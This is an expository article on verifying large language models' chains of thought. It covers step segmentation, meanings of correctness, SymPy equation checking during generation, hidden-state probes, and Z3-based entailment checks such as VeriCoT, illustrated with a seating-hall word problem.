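# Checking a language model's reasoning steps with solvers, waiting for its final answer, and reading its internal signals

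## What there is to check in a chain of reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a large language model writes between a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM 540B, a Google model, which then wrote out such steps for new problems and reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Current models routinely write out their reasoning. A trace is one complete chain of thought together with its answer.

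People and programs can check a reasoning trace in three ways. They can run the steps through an exact tool outside the model, such as a computer algebra system, a logic solver or a proof assistant. They can wait for the final answer and grade only that. Or, if they have access to the network, they can read its internal numbers while it writes and look for signs of error. All three are called checking whether the reasoning is "correct", but that word covers several properties, and a trace can have only some of them.

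### Where one step ends

A step is a unit of a trace that somebody can judge by itself, such as a sentence, a line, or an equation. Researchers have not settled on how to divide a trace into steps. *TRACES* (2026) lists four practices: cutting at tokens or sentences, cutting at the paragraph breaks that models already produce, prompting the model to write a special separator, and asking a model to split the text. Cutting at paragraph breaks seems to be the most common.

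Blank lines are only a rough guide to where one thought ends and the next begins. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), three language models judged whether the train of thought changed at 200 sampled blank lines in each of two datasets. They found a change in 33.5% and 28.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% between the start and end of a single paragraph. So a paragraph rarely holds two thoughts, but about seven in ten blank lines fall in the middle of one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that blank lines can also fall inside code or a multi-line derivation, so it splits the text only at blank lines that follow sentence-ending punctuation.

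Splitting a chain of reasoning into smaller units makes each unit more likely to contain a single kind of mental activity, but it also leaves more units to check. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), switching from paragraphs to sentences on 100 traces raised the share of units with a single kind of activity from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, so checking every unit takes 1.63 times as many verdicts. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses equations as units instead of paragraphs or sentences. Its program extracts finished equations from the text as the model writes, and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.

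How we divide a chain of reasoning into steps determines what each verdict refers to. Suppose a model writes "twelve rows of 20 make 220, and three quarters of that is 165". The first equation is false and the second is true, so a single verdict on the whole sentence can't show which one is wrong.

### One problem, three bad traces

A hall has 14 rows of 20 seats. Two rows stay closed, and tickets fill three quarters of the open seats. How many seats do the tickets fill? The twelve open rows have 240 seats, and three quarters of 240 is 180. The table shows this solution beside three faulty ones. The final-answer check compares the last number in each solution with 180, and the arithmetic check tests whether each equation is correct, without using the problem statement.

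| Trace | Equations | Final-answer check | Arithmetic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 × 20 = 240; ¾ × 240 = 180 | Right | Both true |
| A | 12 × 20 = 220; ¾ × 220 = 165 | Wrong | First false, second true |
| B | 14 × 20 = 280; ¾ × 280 = 210 | Wrong | Both true |
| C | 12 × 20 = 220; ¾ × 220 = 180 | Right | Both false |

Both checks reject trace A, and the arithmetic check also locates the error. The two checks give different results on B and C. Improving either check would not change this, because the arithmetic in B is sound and the answer in C is right.

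Trace B drops a condition of the problem. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which sorts reasoning errors into types, calls this "missing constraints" and separates it from calculation errors. The line where B goes wrong is hard to locate. "The hall has 14 × 20 = 280 seats" is true, and a good solution could begin with it and then subtract 40. The mistake is treating 280 as the number of open seats, and neither equation shows this.

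Models produce traces like Trace C fairly often. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions and right in 154. Of those 154, 130 had no error and 24 (about 16%) had an error in the reasoning.

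Other estimates range from much lower to much higher. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, 66 of 996 right answers (6.63%) had very low process scores. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a figure of 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics from the 2024 benchmark ProcessBench. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for shortcuts in solutions to frontier science questions. After correcting its automatic labels against the judgement of PhD experts, it put the rate for the three strongest models at about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. Averaging these numbers would make little sense because false lines, thin derivations and shortcuts are different faults. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, annotated right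 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand and found that flawed steps were more common on harder problem sets.

### Five things "correct" can mean

In the most familiar sense, a chain of reasoning is correct if its final answer is right. This is easy to judge if a correct solution is already available. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

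Another property to check is whether a step follows from earlier ones, meaning that it must be true if they are. Logicians call this entailment. In trace A, 165 follows from 220, but in trace C, 180 does not. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes entailment and contradiction from a third case, in which a step is consistent with everything before it but does not follow from it. "The closed rows are at the back" would be such a step in the hall problem.

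Another thing to check is the truth of a step's premises, which may be earlier results or outside facts. The second line of trace A is a valid inference from a false number. Logic alone cannot catch this error, since an argument from "the sky is purple" (Feng and colleagues' example) can be valid. They use a language model as a judge to screen out such premises.

A trace reads the problem correctly if it gets the facts in the question right, which trace B fails to do. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as part of groundedness, which also covers any documents supplied with the question, and they separate it from validity, the soundness of the inference. A checker can be good at judging one but weaker at judging the other. On REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, one small classifier judged groundedness well but scored more than ten points below prompted language models on validity.

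Finally, a step may or may not help reach the goal. The true statement that the hall has 280 seats helps if the solution goes on to subtract the closed rows, but doesn't help if it starts over with twelve rows. Lee and Hockenmaier call this utility. In some of the work they survey, utility means progress along a known solution, and in other work it means the probability of reaching the right answer from that point.

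Other lists divide these properties differently. Lee and Hockenmaier list coherence separately, for steps such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" when the trace never explained the 42, though they concede that judgements of coherence are subjective. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. A trace can have all five properties above and still be unfaithful, if the model reached 180 some other way and the written steps played no part.

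All these properties are harder to apply once a trace has gone wrong. The second line of trace A follows from the line before it, but the number of filled seats is not 165, so it is unclear whether the line should count as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) marks only the position of the first wrong step in each trace because of this ambiguity. Yeadon and colleagues also label the first false step, defined as the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They do not count trying an approach and giving it up as an error, but they do count any false claim made along the way.

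Even with that definition, people and models disagree about where the error is. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of traces and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%. When both marked a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. Any measure of how well a check locates errors therefore has some uncertainty, because it depends on such labels.

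### Tools outside the model, signals inside it

There are three kinds of external checkers. A computer algebra system such as SymPy works out the two sides of an equation and compares them. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses the SMT solver Z3 to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only with a proof that it can check line by line. Before a solver or proof assistant can check a step, the step must be translated from ordinary language into a formula. Researchers usually use a language model for this translation, which is called formalization.

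A checker is sound for a property if everything it passes has that property. If it passes 50 equations and only 47 are true, it is not sound, and its precision, the share of passed equations that are true, is 94%. A checker can be sound for one property and not for another. A calculator that passes both lines of trace B has made no mistake about arithmetic, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Coverage is the share of steps or traces on which a checker can return a verdict. A checker that can evaluate six steps out of ten has 60% coverage. Exact checkers often have low coverage. Feng and colleagues ran their Z3-based method on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, over ProofWriter, a set of small logic puzzles. The method validated 45.2% of the traces. Of those, 94.1% had the right final answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. On questions of tax law, it validated only 15.2%. Coverage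 is at least as high as the validation rate, because it also includes traces that the solver shows to be contradictory.

A checker raises a false alarm when it flags something correct as an error. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had a domain expert review 189 flags that its arithmetic check had raised in correct answers. The expert found that 171 marked real errors and 18 were false alarms. A language model that judged the steps in the same benchmark did worse, as only 7 of its 15 flags marked real errors. Exact tools raise false alarms partly because they lack context. For example, √(x²) = x is true in a problem where x is a length, but a program that tests the equation in isolation will reject it if it tries negative values of x.

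A model's internal signals include its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network holds as the model processes a token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 holds about 131,000 such numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors to predict something, such as whether the model is about to make a mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used probes on three-digit addition to predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's sum was right. Longer reasoning is a harder test than this very controlled setting.

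A probe usually returns a score, whereas an exact tool returns a yes or no. Scores are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random correct trace is ranked above a random wrong one. Say two correct traces score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong trace, the score orders three correctly and gets one backwards (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

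Scores are also useful for choosing among traces. In best-of-N, a model writes N traces for one problem and a verifier keeps the one with the highest score. With the four traces in the table, N is 4, and a verifier that counted true equations would have to choose at random between the sound trace and B. Zhang and colleagues drew eight traces per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of problems, which is the highest accuracy any verifier could reach by choosing among them. A majority vote among the eight already reached 66.2%.

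### Looking back and looking forward

Traces A and C both begin with the line 12 × 20 = 220. We can judge this line by whether it is valid, or by whether a trace that begins with it will end at 180. The line is invalid in both traces, but one of them still ended at 180. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls these two kinds of judgement retrospective and prospective. The term "process reward model", for a trained model that scores each step, covers both.

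The usual way to obtain a forward-looking score is to have a model finish the trace several times. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a score of 0.6 when three of five continuations reach the right answer. A false line can also score 0.6, because the model may later correct the error or make a second one that cancels it. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations, and in one version of their labels they counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. Under that rule, a single continuation like trace C is enough for the step 12 × 20 = 220 to be labelled correct.

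Conversely, a true step in a very hard problem can score zero because the model never manages to finish from there. The score therefore depends on both the step and the model that continues from it, and would change if a stronger model took over, even though the truth of the step would not. The score may be the right quantity for deciding whether to abandon a trace halfway, but it is a poor guide to whether the step can be reused elsewhere.

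### The price of a verdict and the wait for it

Checks differ in how much computation they use and how long one must wait for a verdict. Comparing a final answer with a known solution takes almost no computation, but it cannot begin until the model has written the whole trace. In the experiments of Elimelech and colleagues, traces averaged 3,320 tokens per answer for Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025. Their equation checker used about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per check and ran while the model kept writing. When it found a false equation, the model had on average written only 1.4 to 15.6 further tokens that had to be discarded, depending on the model. Most of the overhead, 6–7% more tokens per answer, came from the model redoing its work after the correction.

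Liu and colleagues verify the steps of a trace in parallel, which shortens the wait without changing the amount of computation. Forward-looking scores by continuation take a lot of both time and computation, since eight continuations for each step of a ten-step trace add up to 80. The methods also differ in the labels they need. The equation checker needs none, while a final-answer check needs a solution for every problem and a probe needs examples of right and wrong work to train on.

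For each kind of check, we need to find out which of the five properties it measures and how many tokens, how much time and how many labels it requires.

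## Checking arithmetic and algebra while the model writes

Researchers were already giving language models calculators in 2021, a year before the work on chain-of-thought prompting. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, describes a model trained on solutions with calculations in double angle brackets. When the model wrote a bracketed calculation during a test, a program evaluated it in Python and replaced the model's result. The model's own number remained if it wrote the calculation without brackets or if Python could not evaluate it. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes using the same brackets to check the dataset itself. A program found the calculations by pattern matching, recomputed them in SymPy, and confirmed that the results were close to the recorded ones.

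In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model wrote a short Python program instead of a worked calculation, and the Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. With Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gain was much larger on GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. There, PAL scored 61.2%, against 23.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. In 16 of 25 cases examined, the chains of thought for the small-number and large-number versions of a question had nearly identical wording, so the model's main trouble was with arithmetic rather than planning.

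However, a program cannot correct a bad plan. In one of their examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back. The chain of thought ends with 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is right, but the returned loaves should be added, which gives 74.

In both approaches the model decides what to hand over, and having that option doesn't always help newer models. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) tested models on integrals, limits, differential equations and other symbolic problems, with and without code. With code, GPT-4o's score rose from 16.8% to 35.3%, but o4-mini's fell slightly, from 78.1% to 76.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 78.5% to 69.5%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the problems these stronger models fail are mostly ones that a naive call to SymPy can't solve either.

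In a later method by the same three researchers, Elimelech and colleagues, a separate program decides when to check, rather than the model. The model writes as usual, and the program reads the text as it appears, tests the equations it finds, and interrupts the model when one is false.

### From a line of text to a correction

The model's text arrives in small chunks. After each chunk, the program searches the new text for completed equations using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching strings of characters. Some earlier systems call a second model, or a copy of the first, to work out what a passage claims. Pattern matching doesn't need the extra model call, but it misses claims written in words, such as "Twelve rows of 20 make 220."

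The program then skips equations with a single symbol on one side, such as x = θ/A, because these are usually definitions. It also skips very short claims and claims it has already judged. Finally, it skips equations whose two sides contain different symbols, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these usually state a condition to solve rather than a fact about every x.

These filters are rough. They skip the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 because x appears on only one side, and they would skip the mistake (x + 1)² − x² = 1 for the same reason. The equation x² = 2x + 3 has x on both sides, so it would pass the filters as Elimelech and colleagues describe them. The test would then reject it because it is false for nearly every x, even though it is a valid equation to solve.

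SymPy evaluates both sides of each remaining equation. If the equation has no free symbols, one comparison is enough. Otherwise SymPy substitutes sampled values for the symbols and compares the results, following ASyMOB's procedure for grading final answers. That procedure draws random values five times and accepts a relative difference below 0.002%.

The obvious alternative is to have SymPy simplify the difference between the two sides and check whether the result is zero. That can be slow, and it can fail even when the two sides are equal. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of ½√x, which the computer algebra system Mathematica returned as e raised to the power ½(log x − 2 log 2). They also wrote five complicated expressions equal to 1, and SymPy failed to recognise two of them.

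Each check has one of four outcomes: the equation holds, it doesn't hold, SymPy can't evaluate it, or time runs out. The program interrupts the model only when the equation doesn't hold, so the model keeps writing when a check is inconclusive.

When a check fails, the program deletes everything the model wrote after the false line. It keeps the false line because the correction refers to it. The program then inserts the correction, which reads like the model's own writing. It begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the values of the two sides, and ends by proposing to redo the step. The model continues from there. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

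Elimelech and colleagues stress that the message contains neither the correct derivation nor the final answer. This is true of most algebra, where the two values only show that the two sides differ for some input. But for a purely numerical line, one of the two values is the correct result. For example, if the false line equates a definite integral with a wrong formula, the message gives the integral's decimal value, and the model can compare its next attempt with it.

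The three faulty solutions to the hall problem, whose right answer is 180, would get different results from this check, assuming the equations are long enough to pass the filter for short claims.

- Trace A begins with 12 × 20 = 220. The check fails, and the message gives 240 and 220 as the two values. The model now has the right number of seats and will probably reach 180.
- Trace B forgets the closed rows, but both of its equations hold, so nothing interrupts the model and it answers 210.
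- Trace C also begins with 12 × 20 = 220, but a second mistake would have brought it back to 180. The program interrupts it just as it interrupts A. The repaired trace is sound, but the final answer is no better than before.

### What agreement at a few points establishes

Two expressions that agree at five random points are probably equal, but this is not a proof. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the risk of error. As stated in *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026), the lemma applies to a nonzero polynomial of degree d. If the values of its variables are drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S, the polynomial equals zero at that point with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S. To test whether two polynomials are equal, we apply the lemma to their difference.

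The two sides of the common mistake (x + 1)² = x² + 1 differ by 2x, which has degree 1 and is zero only at x = 0. Any other value refutes the identity. At x = 3, for example, the sides are 16 and 10. If the program draws x at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, one draw misses the mistake with probability 1/100, and five independent draws all miss it with probability one in ten billion. For a difference of degree 20 and a set of 1,000 values, the probability of missing a mistake is at most 2% for one draw and about three in a billion for five.

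The lemma doesn't apply to square roots, logarithms or anything else that isn't a polynomial. The two sides of √(4x²) = 2x agree at every positive x and disagree at every negative x, so if the program draws only positive values, the equation passes however many it draws. It should pass in the many problems where x must be positive. For instance, a sample integral from Shalyt and colleagues comes with the instruction to assume that all its constants are real and positive. Drawing negative values too would catch the mistake where x can be negative, but would also raise false alarms where it can't. The checker can't distinguish the two cases because it never reads the problem statement.

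The tolerance causes errors in both directions. With a relative tolerance of 0.002%, or one part in 50,000, the check accepts 250 × 240 = 60,001. It rejects "ln 2 = 0.693", which is off by 0.02%, ten times the tolerance, even though this rounding would usually be acceptable. A tighter tolerance would catch more wrong results but also reject more harmless rounding.

Finally, SymPy can only compare expressions that have been parsed correctly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists pairs of equivalent answers that SymPy marked as different, including −4in and −4ni, where one had the imaginary unit in upright type. When Shalyt and colleagues graded final answers, the standard converter failed on about 9%, so they used a language model to convert those. The online checker makes no model calls, so it can't do the same.

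### What the checker gained

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB. They used three open models: two versions of Qwen3 from 2025 and Google's Gemma 4 from 2026. Each model answered every problem five times without the checker and five times with it.

| Model | Right without checker | Right with checker | Problems right all five times | Tokens per answer | Answers interrupted |
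|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 796 → 958 | 3,320 → 3,520 | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 428 → 451 | 2,579 → 2,748 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 254 → 255 | 1,753 → 1,877 | 21.8% |

All three models improved, but Qwen3-4B only slightly. Its gain of 1.4 points is not much larger than the stated 1.0-point uncertainty in its score with the checker, and it solved only one more problem consistently. For Qwen3-30B, the checker removed about 15% of the wrong answers.

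The checks take only milliseconds and add few tokens, but the accuracy gained per extra token differs between models. Over 100 answers, Qwen3-30B wrote about 20,000 extra tokens and got 5.6 more answers right. That is roughly 3,600 extra tokens per additional correct answer, slightly more than the length of one of its ordinary answers. Qwen3-4B needed about 8,900, the length of five of its ordinary answers.

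To see where the gain came from, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same detection rule over the finished answers from the unchecked runs and compared the flagged ones with flagged answers from the checked runs. Accuracy on flagged answers was higher with checking, by 10.2 points for Qwen3-30B, 6.4 for Gemma and 6.0 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on unflagged answers hardly changed. Together, these results are good evidence that the interruptions caused the improvement.

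The gain is weaker evidence that the models needed to be told which line was wrong, because the message both points to an error and makes the model stop and reconsider. Elimelech and colleagues note that other researchers have lengthened a model's reasoning just by adding text that prompts it to continue. Their own experiment compares checked runs only with uninterrupted ones. A third set of runs, interrupted in the same way after randomly chosen lines, would show how much the checking itself contributes. They cite earlier studies in which models asked to reconsider without outside feedback failed to improve, and sometimes got worse, so the checking probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

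The method helped most on problems that a model sometimes solved without it. Elimelech and colleagues grouped problems by how many of four unchecked attempts were right, then measured the gain on the remaining attempt. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose by 8.4 to 8.8 points on problems with one to three correct attempts, which accounted for about 82% of the total gain. This fits the design, because correcting a slip doesn't supply a missing solution method.

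ASyMOB's problems also suit an equation checker unusually well because none are word problems. Little in the wording can be misinterpreted, and most of the model's work consists of equations. The 35,368 problems are variants of 100 originals. The confidence intervals reflect variation between the five runs, not the choice of problems, so they probably understate the uncertainty about other kinds of mathematics.

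### Flags on answers that were right

Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of the problems wrong, but the detection rule flagged 53 to 55% of its answers. Even if the rule had flagged every wrong answer, it would also have flagged correct answers to at least 15% of the problems.

The true figure must be higher, because the rule did not flag every wrong answer. Across the three models, it found a false equation in 22 to 72% of wrong answers. If we assume the highest rate for Qwen3-30B, flagged wrong answers make up 27% of all its answers (72% of the 37.6% that were wrong). Flagged right answers then make up at least another 26%. So about half or more of the flagged answers were right without any help, and at least two in five right answers contained a line that failed the check.

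The pattern is different for Qwen3-4B. It got 76.6% of its answers wrong, and the rule flagged at least 22% of those, or about 17% of all its answers. The rule flagged only 21 to 22% of all answers, so at most about 5% of all answers were correct but flagged.

A flagged trace may still end in the right answer because the model noticed its false line and went back, or abandoned the attempt that contained it. The model may also have made a second mistake that cancelled the first, as in trace C. In all these cases the flag is accurate, and interrupting the model early might save it some work.

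The other explanation is false alarms. The flagged line may have been true under the problem's assumptions, or it may have been a rounded value, a condition to solve, or an expression that SymPy misread. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a check without context can reject claims that hold in the problem. The model still receives a message that the line is wrong, and it may spoil a good derivation by acting on it.

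Some flags on correct answers probably mark real errors that the model later fixed, and others are probably false alarms, but nobody has published a count for this checker. The 10.2-point gain among flagged answers shows that the interruptions helped more than they hurt overall. False alarms could still be common, since a model may recheck a correct line, find nothing wrong and carry on. In the engineering benchmark EngTrace, an expert judged about one in ten flags on correct answers to be a false alarm, but that was a different checker on different problems. Someone could settle this by reading a few hundred flagged correct answers and noting whether the model later corrected the flagged line.

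The checker can be useful as a source of corrections even if it flags many right answers. It would work badly as a filter for Qwen3-30B, because discarding every flagged answer would remove at most 27 wrong answers in a hundred and at least 26 right ones.

Elimelech and colleagues also report that 21 to 51% of the wrong answers with a detected error became right with intervention. This overstates the effect of the correction, because some of those answers would have been right on a second attempt even without it. Qwen3-30B was right in 62.4% of its unchecked attempts but solved only 29% of the problems all five times, so its results varied considerably from run to run. The gain in accuracy among flagged answers is a better measure of the correction's effect.

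### Asking the model for checkable steps

Many of the problems above come from extracting equations from ordinary text. Other researchers avoid this by making the model write its steps in a fixed format. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), a scientific calculation becomes a series of named operations with inputs, outputs and units. A program reruns each operation and compares the result to within 0.001%. It also checks that the units match, treating joules as equivalent to kg·m²/s². The unit check catches errors that comparing numbers alone would miss, but the program still can't check whether the model chose the right operation, and the paper doesn't claim to guarantee scientific correctness.

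*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to logic puzzles in which, for example, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet and house. The model makes one claim per turn, such as "Alice, pet, cat". A program called a constraint propagator keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. After accepting this claim, the program removes the cat from everyone else's options, and if that leaves Bob with only the dog, it fills in the dog. When a claim conflicts with the table, the program reports the contradiction and the model tries again. In a second version, the program also follows each accepted claim with a hint that names the unfilled entry with the fewest remaining options and lists them.

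On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with an ordinary chain of thought, 12 with the checker, and all 14 with the checker and hints. A smaller experiment tested hints and error reports separately, running six of the puzzles three times. The model solved every puzzle in every run with hints alone, but 72% with error reports alone. When it failed, it had usually stopped making progress and had rarely contradicted itself. So the improvement came mostly from telling the model where to look next, and less from catching false claims.

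The hints also reveal part of the solution. Usmanova and colleagues say a hint lists the remaining options and not the answer, but in the sample run they print, two of the four hints list just one option. The comparison with ordinary chains of thought is doubtful too. Claude Sonnet scored 0% without the checker because the program that read its answers could not handle their format, and Usmanova and colleagues say those scores need redoing. Haiku's score of zero on 35 puzzles from another benchmark also looks low enough to be worth checking, since some of those puzzles have only two houses.

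A fixed format can also make the model worse at problems it would otherwise solve. On 35 algebra questions, Haiku got 31 right with an ordinary chain of thought and 23 with the checker alone. Adding hints brought it back to 31. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that splits a mathematics problem into parts, solves them and verifies each with SymPy. The verifier passed all 42 of its own tests and caught real mistakes, such as a discriminant of 16m + 12 that should have been 8m − 4. But the system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 each time. The problems were too easy to show any benefit from the system, but the results do show that a reliable verifier can't make up for dividing a problem badly. The method of Elimelech and colleagues has an advantage here because it lets the model write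 as it likes until a check fails.

The constraint propagator also cannot check claims against the puzzle's clues, which only the model reads. Its table starts with every option open, so the propagator will accept any first claim, including "Alice has the cat" when the clues give her the fish. If the model later claims correctly that Bob has the cat, the propagator will reject that claim as a contradiction. Usmanova and colleagues state that an accepted claim is consistent with the claims before it but need not follow from the clues.

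## Checking whether a step follows, with a logic solver

A logic solver can test whether a step follows from what the problem states, once a person or a model has translated the problem and the step into formulas. The equation checker and the constraint propagator do not test this.

### Entailment as a failed search for a counterexample

If a set of statements can all be true together, an SMT solver such as Z3 returns "sat", usually with values that make them true. If they can't, it returns "unsat".

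Premises entail a claim G if no situation makes them true and G false. This gives a test that a solver can run:

**P₁, …, Pₙ entail G exactly when P₁, …, Pₙ and not-G cannot all be true together.**

In the hall problem, the premises are that there are 14 rows, 2 are closed, the number of open rows is the total minus the number closed, and each open row has 20 seats. To test the claim "there are 240 open seats", we give the solver these premises along with "the number of open seats is not 240". The premises imply that there are 20 × (14 − 2) = 240 open seats, so the solver returns "unsat", which shows that the claim follows.

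A second query, with G in place of not-G, tests whether the premises contradict the claim. The two queries together have four possible results:

| Premises with G | Premises with not-G | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | G follows |
| Impossible | Possible | The premises contradict G |
| Possible | Possible | G is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

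The last row shows why a checker must test the premises for consistency first. If the premises can't all be true, adding not-G doesn't change that, so the entailment test succeeds for every claim G. Suppose a checker stored trace A's false line, which gives 220 open seats, alongside the facts from the question. The stored statements would then require 240 to equal 220, and the checker would accept that tickets fill any number of seats, including both 165 and 180.

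The solver can reject trace B, which the equation checker could not do. The premises together with "there are 280 open seats" require 240 to equal 280, so the solver reports a contradiction. This result depends on what 280 counts in the formula. If the translator takes the line to mean "the hall has 280 seats in total", the line follows from the premises, and the contradiction appears in the next line of trace B, which states that tickets fill 210 seats.

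The solver also needs the premise about the two closed rows. If the translator overlooks it, as the model did in trace B, the solver will find that the conclusion of 280 open seats follows.

### Letting the solver answer the whole problem

Researchers used solvers to answer questions before using them to check traces. In three systems from 2023, a language model translates the whole problem into logic and a solver works out the answer. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) describes how they differ. Logic-LM uses the solver's feedback to repair a bad translation. LINC translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to "and", "or" and "not". It then takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of translation errors. In SatLM, the model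 states the constraints and the solver computes the answer. The Logic-LM paper reported sizable gains over chains of thought on the ProofWriter logic puzzles and on PrOntoQA, a similar set about fictional categories.

Those gains have mostly disappeared for newer models on the same kinds of puzzles. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches with one attempt each and no repairs or voting. On ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and a set of ordering puzzles, a solver improved strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than one percentage point, and sometimes not at all. These puzzles need at most about five steps of deduction, and the models solve nearly all of them without help.

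Models with a solver still held up better on longer problems, retaining 76.7% of their accuracy on synthetic problems that need 14 to 17 steps, compared with 62.2% for chains of thought. Irrelevant facts and rules also hurt the solver approach less. The synthetic problems use only simple if-then rules, which suit a solver and could bias this comparison in its favour. But Wang and colleagues also discarded problems where a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which could bias the comparison the other way because it probably removed some that a model would get wrong on its own.

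Model size mattered mainly for translating the reasoning into formulas. Small models often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't parse, while larger ones wrote valid formulas that sometimes had the wrong meaning. Open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters came close to GPT-5 once they could reliably write valid formulas.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that chains of thought were more accurate than methods with a solver. When Qwen2.5 7B translated problems for the solver, its two most common errors were giving a predicate the wrong number of arguments and writing a symbol the solver didn't expect. But chains of thought often missed cases where the right answer was "uncertain". A solver identifies these cases directly, because it finds that both the conclusion and its negation are possible.

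Using a solver to answer the whole problem doesn't show whether the reasoning in a trace is correct. We could compare the solver's answer with the trace's answer, but that would only check the final answer. The approach also requires the problem to state every fact needed for the answer, and legal and medical questions usually depend on facts that nobody writes down.

### Adding missing premises

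VeriCoT, the method of Feng and colleagues, checks a trace step by step and tries to supply the unstated facts. It maintains a store of established statements, which is empty at first, and processes each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. It reuses the names it has already declared, such as a function for a person's birth year. If these aren't enough, a second prompt adds new ones and the model tries again, up to three times. A step that still can't be expressed is labelled "untranslatable".
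2. Z3 tests whether the store contradicts the step. If it does, the label is "contradiction", and the step stays out of the store.
3. Z3 tests whether the store entails the step. If it does, the step passes.
4. If neither holds, a language model proposes premises from the question, a supplied document or common sense, and translates them. Z3 removes any that conflict with the store, then tests whether the rest make the step follow. If not, the label is "ungrounded".
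5. Optionally, a language model judges whether the document supports each premise taken from it, and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable.

A trace passes only if every step does.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

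The trace begins by restating Charlie's birth year and living situation. The store is empty, so nothing in it entails these facts, but the model finds them in the question and adds them as a premise. The next step, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", doesn't follow from the birth year alone, because the solver has no rule relating age to birth year. The model then adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The step now follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

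The next step in the trace is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower rule. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows from the statements already in the store.

Checking a single step this way can take several calls to a language model, while a model can write the example's whole four-step trace in one call. In a version of the example that shows the translation, the calls for the step about Charlie's age include a failed translation, a request for new names, and a second translation. Generating the premise, translating it and judging it takes at least three more calls.

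### Contradicted or only unsupported

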